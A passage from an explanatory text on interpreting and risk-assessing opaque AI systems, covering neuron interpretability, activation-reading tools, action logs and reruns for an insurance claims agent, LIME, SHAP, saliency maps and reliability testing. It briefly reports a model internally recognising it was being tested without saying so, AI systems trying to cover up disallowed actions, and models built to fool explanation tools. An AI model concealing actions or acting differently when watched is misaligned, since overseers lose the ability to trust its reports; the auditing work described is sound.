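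In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. Cammarata helped find that evidence, a circuit in which an image model seemed to hide a car concept among dog neurons, and now thinks it showed ordinary generalisation. Many of the odd combinations that a neuron detects can be explained by how the neuron developed during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

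Cammarata's rough, preliminary estimate is that 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The change is due partly to better tools and partly to definitions, because the percentage depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation to include.

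Other work supports the general direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron is active in answers about two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and who wrote one of the Gospels, but it adds the name "John" in both. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

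### Why readable neurons do not give a readable decision

Knowing what each neuron in a language model does is not enough to explain why the agent refused the claim. In the fraud-detection system described earlier, a person can follow one tree but not the sum of 250, and a language model has far more neurons than that.

Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied at each step while increasing the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest version has many more neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each activation had a sensible description,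 explaining a 650-token refusal letter from the largest model would involve some 186 million of them.

Facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these generally represent related concepts. For the claims agent, this might mean hundreds of active neurons for leaks, plumbing and policy exclusions, with no obvious way to tell which of them determined the decision.

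Ten days after Shone and Dunlap's findings appeared, Lindsey reported in an update that a complete account of a model's mechanisms, long a goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, has proved difficult to produce. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The optimistic findings are compatible with this shift. They remove one reason for thinking that networks are unreadable, namely that their parts have no clear meaning, but they do not explain how the parts combine.

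### Tools that read part of the network

Tools that partly explain language models are already in use, and one of the most convenient for an assessor is the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

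Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used this tool to find cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its output never mentioned this. It also detected user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the model could have inferred from context. An insurer might want to know whether its agent infers a claimant's gender, but finding that information in the model would not show that it affected the refusal. To establish that, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching off the relevant neurons and seeing whether the decision changes.

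The descriptions could also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not directly reward faithful or even readable text, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that translate activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

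Simpler tools also have limits. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model through extra training.

All these tools need access to the network's activations. An insurer that runs an open model on its own computers has this access. One that rents a model over the internet usually does not, and must rely on the provider's audit. Even a thorough audit of the model may cover none of the insurer's documents, instructions or claimants.

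### The record of an agent's actions

An action log records each document the agent opened, each tool it used and what the tool returned, along with the times and the model version. For the refused claim, the log might show that the agent opened the policy, a plumber's report and an adjuster's note, did not open the claimant's photographs, and then refused the claim. The log does not show whether the agent refused because of the report, the note or something else.

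A log of the agent's actions can rule out some explanations. If the agent never opened the photographs and their contents did not reach it by another route, the photographs cannot have influenced the decision, even if the letter refers to "reviewing all the evidence". This only works if separate software keeps the log. Lindsey mentions cases in which AI systems tried to cover up disallowed actions, and an agent that can edit its own log could do the same.

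A complete log also makes experiments possible. The insurer can restore the file as it was, remove the adjuster's note and run the agent again. Since answers vary, one rerun proves little. In their own tests, Guan and colleagues use 30 runs with an influence and 30 without it, and subtract one rate from the other:

effect = p₁ − p₀

Suppose the agent refuses the claim in 24 of 30 runs with the note and 12 of 30 without it. The effect is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference above about 0.23 with these numbers, so the note very probably matters. If the counts were 18 and 15, the effect would be 0.1, which chance could easily produce.

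An insurer that tested hundreds of files and reported only the largest effects would overstate their size, because those effects are likely to be large partly by chance. Guan and colleagues avoid this by using 60% of the runs to select cases and the remaining 40% to measure the effects. When they applied this method to one of their earlier results, an apparent fall in monitorability late in training turned out to be mostly noise.

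Reruns show the insurer how much the note causes the refusal rate to rise, which neither the log nor the agent's stated reasons could show. The note raises the rate by 0.4, to 0.8. If the note never turns a refusal into a payment, it causes about half (0.4 ÷ 0.8) of the refusals that this file would produce. Nobody can tell, however, whether it caused the refusal that the claimant actually received. The method also requires the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn by then.

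### A risk file for the claims agent

US guidance on model risk at banks, which might have served as a template, excludes generative AI. The insurer therefore has to decide for itself which statements about the agent its evidence can support. Some possible entries, using the invented case, are:

| Entry in the risk file | Evidence | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refused the claim without opening the photographs. | Action log | Separate software must keep the log. |
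| The adjuster's note raises the refusal rate on this file by about 40 percentage points. | Reruns from the log | Applies to this file and this version of the model. |
| The agent's reasoning cited the exclusion for gradual leaks. | Chain of thought | Does not establish that the exclusion caused the refusal. |
| The model's internal activity carries information about the claimant's gender. | Tools that read activations | Needs access to the network and a second method to confirm it. Does not show that gender affected the decision. |
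| The agent refuses claims only on grounds that the policy allows. | None of these | Would require knowing every influence on every decision. |

The insurer's board probably wants the last entry most. The insurer can replace it with a narrower entry that covers only the influences it has tested, such as adjusters' notes, postcodes and the claimant's name, and gives the number of files and runs behind each result. It can use the chain of thought and any internal tools to find influences to test, then check them with reruns. An influence that nobody suspects and that leaves no trace in the reasoning text will go untested until someone notices a pattern in the refusals.

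## Can explanation tools be trusted to describe an opaque model?

The reruns of the claims agent tested one influence at a time. The standard tools for explaining opaque loan and image models also work out what happens when inputs change, but they condense the results into a few scores, a picture or a suggested change. A very small model makes it easy to see what this can hide. Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk that an applicant will default from two features:

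| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Low debt** | 5% | 10% |
| **High debt** | 10% | 35% |

The bank refuses anyone with a risk of 15% or more. One refused applicant has both high debt and a missed payment. Each problem alone adds 5 points to the risk, but together they add 30. Removing either one would lower the risk by 25 points, to 10%, and the applicant would get the loan.

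### LIME's local linear fit

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates an opaque model in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Describe the case as a list of components that are either present or absent, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing components at random.
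3. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few components to these results, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

The fit looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the opaque model's output for copy z and π(z) is the weight of that copy.

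Only four versions of the refused applicant exist, so LIME can use them all. If all four have equal weight, the fit gives each problem 15 points. If the applicant's own file has a weight of 1, the two versions with one problem removed have 0.5 each, and the version with neither problem has 0.1, each problem gets 21 points. As the last weight approaches zero, the points for each problem approach 25. The model and the applicant stay the same, so the differences come entirely from a setting that the analyst or the software chose.

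With more features, LIME has to use a random sample of copies, so two runs can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in the fitting procedure.

### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between this applicant's prediction and a baseline prediction. The credit for feature i is

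φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's prediction using only the features in S. The sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the prediction from adding feature i, across every order in which the features could be added one at a time.

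With two features there are only two orders. If the baseline is an applicant with neither problem, the calculation is:

| Order | High debt adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 10 − 5 = 5 | 35 − 10 = 25 |
| Missed payment first | 35 − 10 = 25 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| **Average** | **15** | **15** |

The credits add up to 30 percentage points, exactly the gap between 5% and 35%. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive method has this property while also meeting two further conditions. Absent features must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination.

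These are sensible rules for dividing a total, but the result is easy to misread. An applicant who takes the 15 points as a forecast will expect the risk to fall from 35% to 20% without the missed payment, which would still mean a refusal. The risk would fall to 10%. SHAP assigns 15 points to the missed payment because 20 of the 30 points arise only when both problems occur together, and it splits those 20 equally between them. Adding a missed payment to a clean file raises the risk by 5 points, and removing one from this file lowers it by 25, so the 15 points measure neither effect.

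The credits also depend on the baseline, which SHAP software usually takes from other people's files rather than from an ideal applicant. If the four combinations in the table are equally common, the average prediction is 15%, and each problem gets 10 points instead of 15.

To calculate v(S), the software typically fills in the missing features with values from other files, as if the features were unrelated. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that this produces unrealistic cases when features are related. For example, it might pair an age of 22 with a credit history of 30 years. The model had few or no similar cases in training, so its outputs for such cases mean little, yet these outputs count towards the credits. Exact calculation is also impractical for large models. The 87 features of the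 fraud-detection system form more than 10²⁶ sets, so software has to approximate.

### Saliency maps and counterfactuals

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to how much it matters to the output. The basic version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter. Among its variants, integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, and Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a late layer and highlights whole regions.

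Counterfactual software looks for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, so it needs a way to measure the size of a change. For the refused applicant, either lower debt or a clean payment record would reverse the refusal. Which change is smaller depends on how the software compares a missed payment with several thousand pounds of debt. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by submitting the changed file. But a counterfactual describes only one alternative file, and practical software usually can't guarantee that no closer one exists.

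### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

If a saliency map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output end. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, hardly changed.

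With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several parts of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its relation to the original almost immediately. A person looking at the picture could easily have missed the change in scores. A simple edge detector, which uses neither the network nor its training data, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps.

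In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. If doctors saw such a map for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could learn nothing about the disease from how plausible it looked.

Later work supports part of this result and qualifies the rest. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomisation. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. In its experiments, each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the check.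 The 2018 failures are therefore good evidence against trusting a map because of how it looks, but they do not prove that guided backpropagation never reflects the model.

Passing the randomisation test does not prove that a map highlights what the model really sees, because a method that turned the network's parameters into meaningless noise would also produce a different map after randomisation. Researchers sometimes assume that it does. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, infers this about a new kind of map after finding that randomisation changes the maps a great deal.

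### Tools that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 regularly used several explanation tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it.

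The researchers then compared six tools on eight models and four datasets, and found that disagreement was common. One measure was the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with three shared features score 60%. In a separate survey, 24 data scientists described how they resolve disagreements. In 86% of the answers, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite tool, or said they had no method.

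Two explanation tools can disagree even when both work correctly. For the refused applicant, LIME's 21 points and SHAP's 15 are correct calculations of different quantities. A bank that wants to know what the model would predict without the missed payment needs neither tool, because it can rerun the model without it and get 10%.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation tools agree more. Staff would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but the explanation they received could still be wrong. SHAP and equally weighted LIME both give 15 points here, which would mislead an applicant who took that figure for the effect of paying on time.

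Developers can also design a model so that its explanations mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that based their decisions only on race or gender, yet both tools gave innocuous explanations for them. A harmless-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model does not discriminate, especially when the company under investigation supplies the explanation.

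### The impossibility theorems

Suppose a model predicts risk from income alone. It predicts a 20% risk for an applicant who earns £40,000, and its average prediction for all applicants is also 20%. SHAP credits must add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average, so the credit for income is zero. It would be zero whether the predicted risk around £40,000 falls steeply with income, rises steeply or stays flat, so the applicant cannot tell from the explanation whether earning more would help.

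Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (published in PNAS in 2024) that this problem is general. No rule that uses only a feature's credit can be guaranteed to do better than guessing at telling apart any two ways a model might respond to that feature near a given case, such as rising and falling. If the rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model that responds the first way, it is wrong about 90% of the time for some models that respond the second way.

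The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The credits add up to the difference from the baseline, and in a model without interactions each feature gets the credit it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
- The model class is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further off, as moderately large neural networks are.
- The baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood in question.
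- The user knows nothing else that would narrow down the possible models.

The theorem does not cover linear models, which most of these methods describe correctly, or plain gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes. It also describes the worst case, so the methods might work better on the models that banks and hospitals use. To test the methods in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the explanations to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They then checked these predictions by querying the networks directly. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

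Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extended the negative results to more methods. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the decision alone left open. For decision trees of unlimited depth, no finite number of SHAP explanations rules out any such pattern. SHAP explanations become informative once the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth. The same holds for counterfactuals, with one exception. If the counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest one, the applicant learns that any file closer to their own would also be refused, however complicated the model is.

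This standard counts only what a recipient can conclude with certainty, but ruling out even a tiny set of possibilities is enough to meet it. Every real tree has a finite depth, so in practice much depends on whether the recipient knows that depth. A validator can look it up, but a refused applicant usually cannot.

One proposal is to supply the missing knowledge along with the explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give an example from German credit data. According to the card, a refused applicant should open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. Larger savings would also work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the decision. These details make the card far more useful than the savings advice alone.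 However, the model behind this card is a decision tree, which people can read directly if it is small. Producing equally firm statements for a large neural network would probably be much harder.

### The FinRegLab test on credit models

Results from consumer lending are more encouraging. In *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), the US nonprofit research centre FinRegLab summarises tests it ran with two Stanford professors. The team built four models for credit card applications, from a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) with more than forty features to a neural network with several hundred. Seven vendors applied their own explanation tools, and the team also tested the open-source tools SHAP, LIME and permutation importance (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2022). Permutation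 importance shuffles one feature's values among applicants and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

Nobody had a complete and correct explanation of the complex models to check the tools against, so the researchers changed the features that a tool had named as important for a refusal and measured how far the prediction moved. For comparison, they also changed randomly chosen features and features closely related to the named ones. With the best tools, changing the named features moved the prediction more than changing the others did, but with the worst tools it moved the prediction less, and sometimes in an unexpected direction.

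The best tools generally did well on both simple and complex models, and their lead over the others was greatest on the complex ones. Many tools based on SHAP performed well, but some did not, possibly because they implemented the method or sampled the data differently. No tool was best at all three of the study's tasks: explaining refusals, finding the sources of disparities between groups, and supporting model risk management.

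The more faithful tools also tended to identify the same features. Their agreement improved substantially when the researchers grouped related features, such as payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. Some apparent disagreement therefore arises only because the tools select different features that are near-duplicates.

Knowing which features matter did not always help lenders fix a problem. Blattner and colleagues found that dropping the features that contributed most to disparities between groups, as some vendors recommended, made models significantly less accurate without making them significantly fairer. Automated searches through many alternative models worked better, though they did not start from an explanation.

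These findings are compatible with the impossibility theorems. FinRegLab examined four models and mainly tested whether the features named by the tools mattered more than others. The theorems concern what a tool's score for one feature can guarantee across all the models in a flexible class. A lender can reasonably rely on a tool that has passed such a test on the lender's own model, but only for the purpose the test covered.

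### Narrow questions with checkable answers

An explanation can be useful without describing the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on new examples. For one message, LIME attributed the prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. LIME had exposed a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the training data but has no valid connection with the task. The researchers could confirm the shortcut by counting words, so LIME's coefficients hardly needed to be exact.

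The tool has to fit the question, though. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 features that were pure noise. SHAP showed that the model was using them, while permutation importance on new data showed that none of them improved its accuracy. Both results were correct, but they suit different purposes. A regulator checking whether a lender's model uses place of birth needs a tool like SHAP, while a developer deciding which features to keep needs one like permutation importance on new data. Molnar and colleagues recommend stating the goal in detail before any analysis, which also makes it harder to pick the most convenient result afterwards.

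Querying a model repeatedly may answer a sufficiently precise question better than any general-purpose tool. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether a ten-pixel watermark affects an image model. If there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change, about 20,000 queries would be enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach is better for testing a suspicion about a few features than for a general search.

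### How a validator can test an explanation

Published ratings of explanation tools cannot replace testing a tool on the model it will explain. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, give SHAP 5 out of 5 and LIME 2 out of 5 for naming only features that influence the output. These scores are the researchers' own judgements of the literature, not measurements. Ye and Chen (2025), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, argue that SHAP and LIME make complex credit models explainable enough for regulated lending, but acknowledge that they did not rigorously compare the tools' fidelity or stability.

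A validator can begin with a model whose explanation is already known. For a linear model with unrelated features, SHAP's credit for a feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Take the scorecard from the beginning, which computes 2 × income − debt − 20 × missed payments, with money in thousands of pounds. Suppose the average applicant earns £45,000, owes £10,000 and has missed 0.2 payments, which gives an average score of 76. For the applicant with £40,000 of income, £15,000 of debt and one missed payment, the credits should be:

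- **Income:** 2 × (40 − 45) = −10
- **Debt:** −1 × (15 − 10) = −5
- **Missed payments:** −20 × (1 − 0.2) = −16

They add up to −31, which takes the score from 76 to the applicant's 45. If a SHAP tool with this baseline gives clearly different numbers, something is wrong with the tool or its settings. The scorecard has no interactions, so the validator should also try a model that has them, such as the table of default risks.

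Next, the validator runs the tool on the real model several times, with different random samples and reasonable settings. If missed payments rank first in six runs and income ranks first in four, the bank has no sound basis for naming either as the main reason for a refusal. The validator can also scramble the model's parameters and check that the explanations change.

The error of LIME's linear fit helps show how well the explanation describes the model. With equal weights, the fit to the table predicts risks of 0%, 15%, 15% and 30%, while the model gives 5%, 10%, 10% and 35%. The error of five percentage points in every case is a sign that separate effects can't fully describe this model. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating this error and showing it to the user, so a validator can reasonably ask a vendor for it.

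The most direct test of an explanation's fidelity is to treat it as a prediction. If missed payments and debt are listed as the main reasons for refusals, changing them should affect the model's output more than changing other features does. The validator can check this on past applications not used to build the tool, using realistic values and including related features in the comparison, as FinRegLab did.

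Counterfactuals are easier to test because each one either reverses the decision or does not. The validator should submit the suggested change alone, then with other changes likely by the time the applicant reapplies, such as being two years older. If 300 randomly chosen counterfactuals all work, the true failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. That result applies only to similar applicants and the current version of the model, so the bank needs to repeat the test after retraining, even if accuracy stays the same.

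## Why is a system that nobody can follow harder to assess for risk?

An assessor who cannot follow a system can still check how often it is right by comparing its outputs with what turned out to be correct. This outcome testing works as well on a neural network as on a short scorecard. But it cannot settle every question about risk, so opacity still makes a system harder to assess.

Outcome testing is often enough for common errors. If a model misreads 5% of X-rays, a test on 1,000 X-rays with known diagnoses will usually measure an error rate between 3.6% and 6.4%. Rare failures are much harder to measure, and a test provides little evidence about cases unlike those it includes.

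### How many failure-free cases does a test need?

Suppose a system fails seriously in a proportion p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without a serious failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the assessor needs so many cases that a system failing at rate p would get through them at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

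Solving this gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives a figure of about 4,600 for 99% confidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), an annex to the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses the same figures.

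Even a good system can easily fail this test. One that fails once in 2,000 cases fails half as often as allowed, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure raises the number of cases needed to about 4,700.

The problem is worse for small groups. If 2% of a hospital's patients have a particular condition, 3,000 randomly chosen cases will include about 60 of them. Sixty cases without a failure show only that the failure rate in that group is below about 5%. The hospital would have to test 150,000 randomly chosen patients to get 3,000 from the group. It could instead collect the group's files, but only if it knew which group to worry about. A readable model helps because it shows which features could make the system treat some patients differently.

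The more often a system is used, the lower its failure rate must be. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) compares a reactor's protection system with a critical system in a car. The reactor might need its protection system 60 times in 30 years. With a failure rate of one in a thousand, there is a 94% chance that it works every time. A million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years make three billion trips. With a failure rate of one in a billion trips, there is only a 5% chance that the system never fails in any of the cars.

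Testing a system by its outcomes also requires knowing the right answers. A bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot count how many it was wrong to refuse.

### Failure rates too small to test

Some systems must be so reliable that nobody can test them for long enough to confirm it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives the standard calculation for a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Such a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, which is more than a million years. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. To meet the 95% rule, they would need about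 three times as much running time, with no failures. Driverless cars raise the same problem, measured in miles instead of hours.

Testers usually fix bugs as they go, so they might try to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from real programs. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

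They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If testing one input takes R seconds, the system receives K inputs an hour, and its probability of failure over t hours must be P, the expected test time in seconds is about

R × K × t ÷ P

If each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, a system that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that receives one a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli call these figures optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and because somebody has to check each answer.

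Many of the AI systems that banks and hospitals use fit this exception. A lender might receive a few hundred applications a day, and a computer could score a million old ones overnight, so computing time is rarely the obstacle. The lender is more likely to run out of old applications with known outcomes, or to find that the old applications no longer resemble the new ones.

### What other evidence can add

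In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether other kinds of evidence could make up for the missing tests. In their example, an observer who has no prior reason to trust a program, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To justify much more confidence, the observer needs good reasons for trust that do not come from the test.

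A developer's track record is one such reason. If all n of a company's earlier products met their reliability target, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the next product has a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) of meeting its target. After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 11/12, or 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of falling short. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of that similarity for software.

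Other methods also provide limited assurance. Developers can have separate teams write versions of the same program and compare the outputs, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematicians can prove that a program meets its formal specification, but the specification may leave out something important. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining all this evidence improves confidence somewhat, but falls far short of establishing a failure rate such as 10⁻⁹ before a system goes into use.

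Designers can respond by relying less on the complicated part of a system. Littlewood describes the protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, which combines 100,000 lines of software with a much simpler hard-wired backup. Suppose the software fails on one demand in 10,000, and the backup has a 1% chance of containing any design fault. If the two are independent, the pair fails on no more than one demand in a million. Nobody could realistically test the pair enough to show this directly. The assessor can justify the 1% only because the backup is simple enough to check thoroughly, so being able to follow even one part of a system can replace a great deal of testing.

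The software's reliability was harder to establish. The original requirement was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but the experts who weighed the evidence agreed that it supported a claim of only one in 1,000. They then re-examined the safety of the whole plant and found that this lower reliability was sufficient.

### When future cases differ from the tests

All these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones. Daniels and Tudor think that failure rates for software are often misleading, and give the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The 3/p rule would then put its failure rate below one in 11,000 hours, even though it would fail the next day.

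A distribution shift is a change between the cases a system was built and tested on and the cases it handles in use. It might occur when a hospital buys a new scanner or a recession changes who applies for loans. Developers usually test a model on cases that come from the same source as the training data but were held back from training. Even a large number of these cases gives developers no information about a later shift.

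Shifts in the data are especially dangerous when a model relies on a shortcut, like the word "Posting" in the newsgroup messages examined with LIME. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so a model that used the ink would do better on held-back images than one that ignored it. In use, the model would see skin that no doctor had marked yet. More testing on images from the same source would only have made the model look better.

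Sometimes the training data don't determine which pattern a model should use. Suppose almost every past borrower with a missed payment also had an overdraft. One model might rely on missed payments and another on overdrafts, and both would be equally accurate on cases held back from training. If the bank then started giving overdrafts to all its customers, the second model would begin refusing good applicants. Zhang and colleagues trained a similar pair of additive models on different but related features.

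D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back cases. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training. The models covered image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In every area, models with nearly equal scores on held-back cases behaved differently in stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs to probe particular behaviour. A bank that retrains its model on the same data and gets the same accuracy may therefore have a model that will respond differently to the next recession. (The abundance of equally good models can also make it easier to find a simple one.)

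Stress tests work on opaque systems too. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds: comparing performance across groups, testing on data from a changed setting, and altering one detail of a case to see whether the output changes unexpectedly. But testers can look only for problems they have thought of. They have to guess which relationships an opaque system relies on, whereas they can go through every relationship in a readable model and ask whether it will still hold after a change.

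### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes this work, which used data from about 14,000 patients. The most accurate model was a neural network with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

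The researchers also trained a rule-based model on the same data. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The records did show this pattern, because patients with both conditions had usually gone straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If hospitals had used such a model to decide whom to send home, they would have withheld the treatment that made these patients low-risk.

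Testing the model against recorded outcomes would not have revealed the danger. Suppose 5% of asthma patients died with intensive care, and 20% would have died without it. A model that predicts a 5% risk matches the old records, including those held back for testing. Its prediction becomes wrong only when doctors act on it by withholding intensive care, so using the model causes the distribution shift.

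The researchers found this fault by reading the rule-based model, not the network. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that no rule had revealed. Their fear was reasonable, because when Caruana and colleagues later trained additive models on the same data, the curves showed the asthma effect and similar ones for heart disease and chest pain. Doctors could then remove or change those terms, but they still needed medical knowledge to recognize them as dangerous, because a curve's shape alone doesn't show that it is wrong.

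### COVID-19 models that recognised where an X-ray came from

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models. As in the original studies, the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different places. The 112,120 negative images were from a single US hospital, while the 408 positive ones came from scientific papers and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources, even one with no medical relevance, would therefore separate the two groups.

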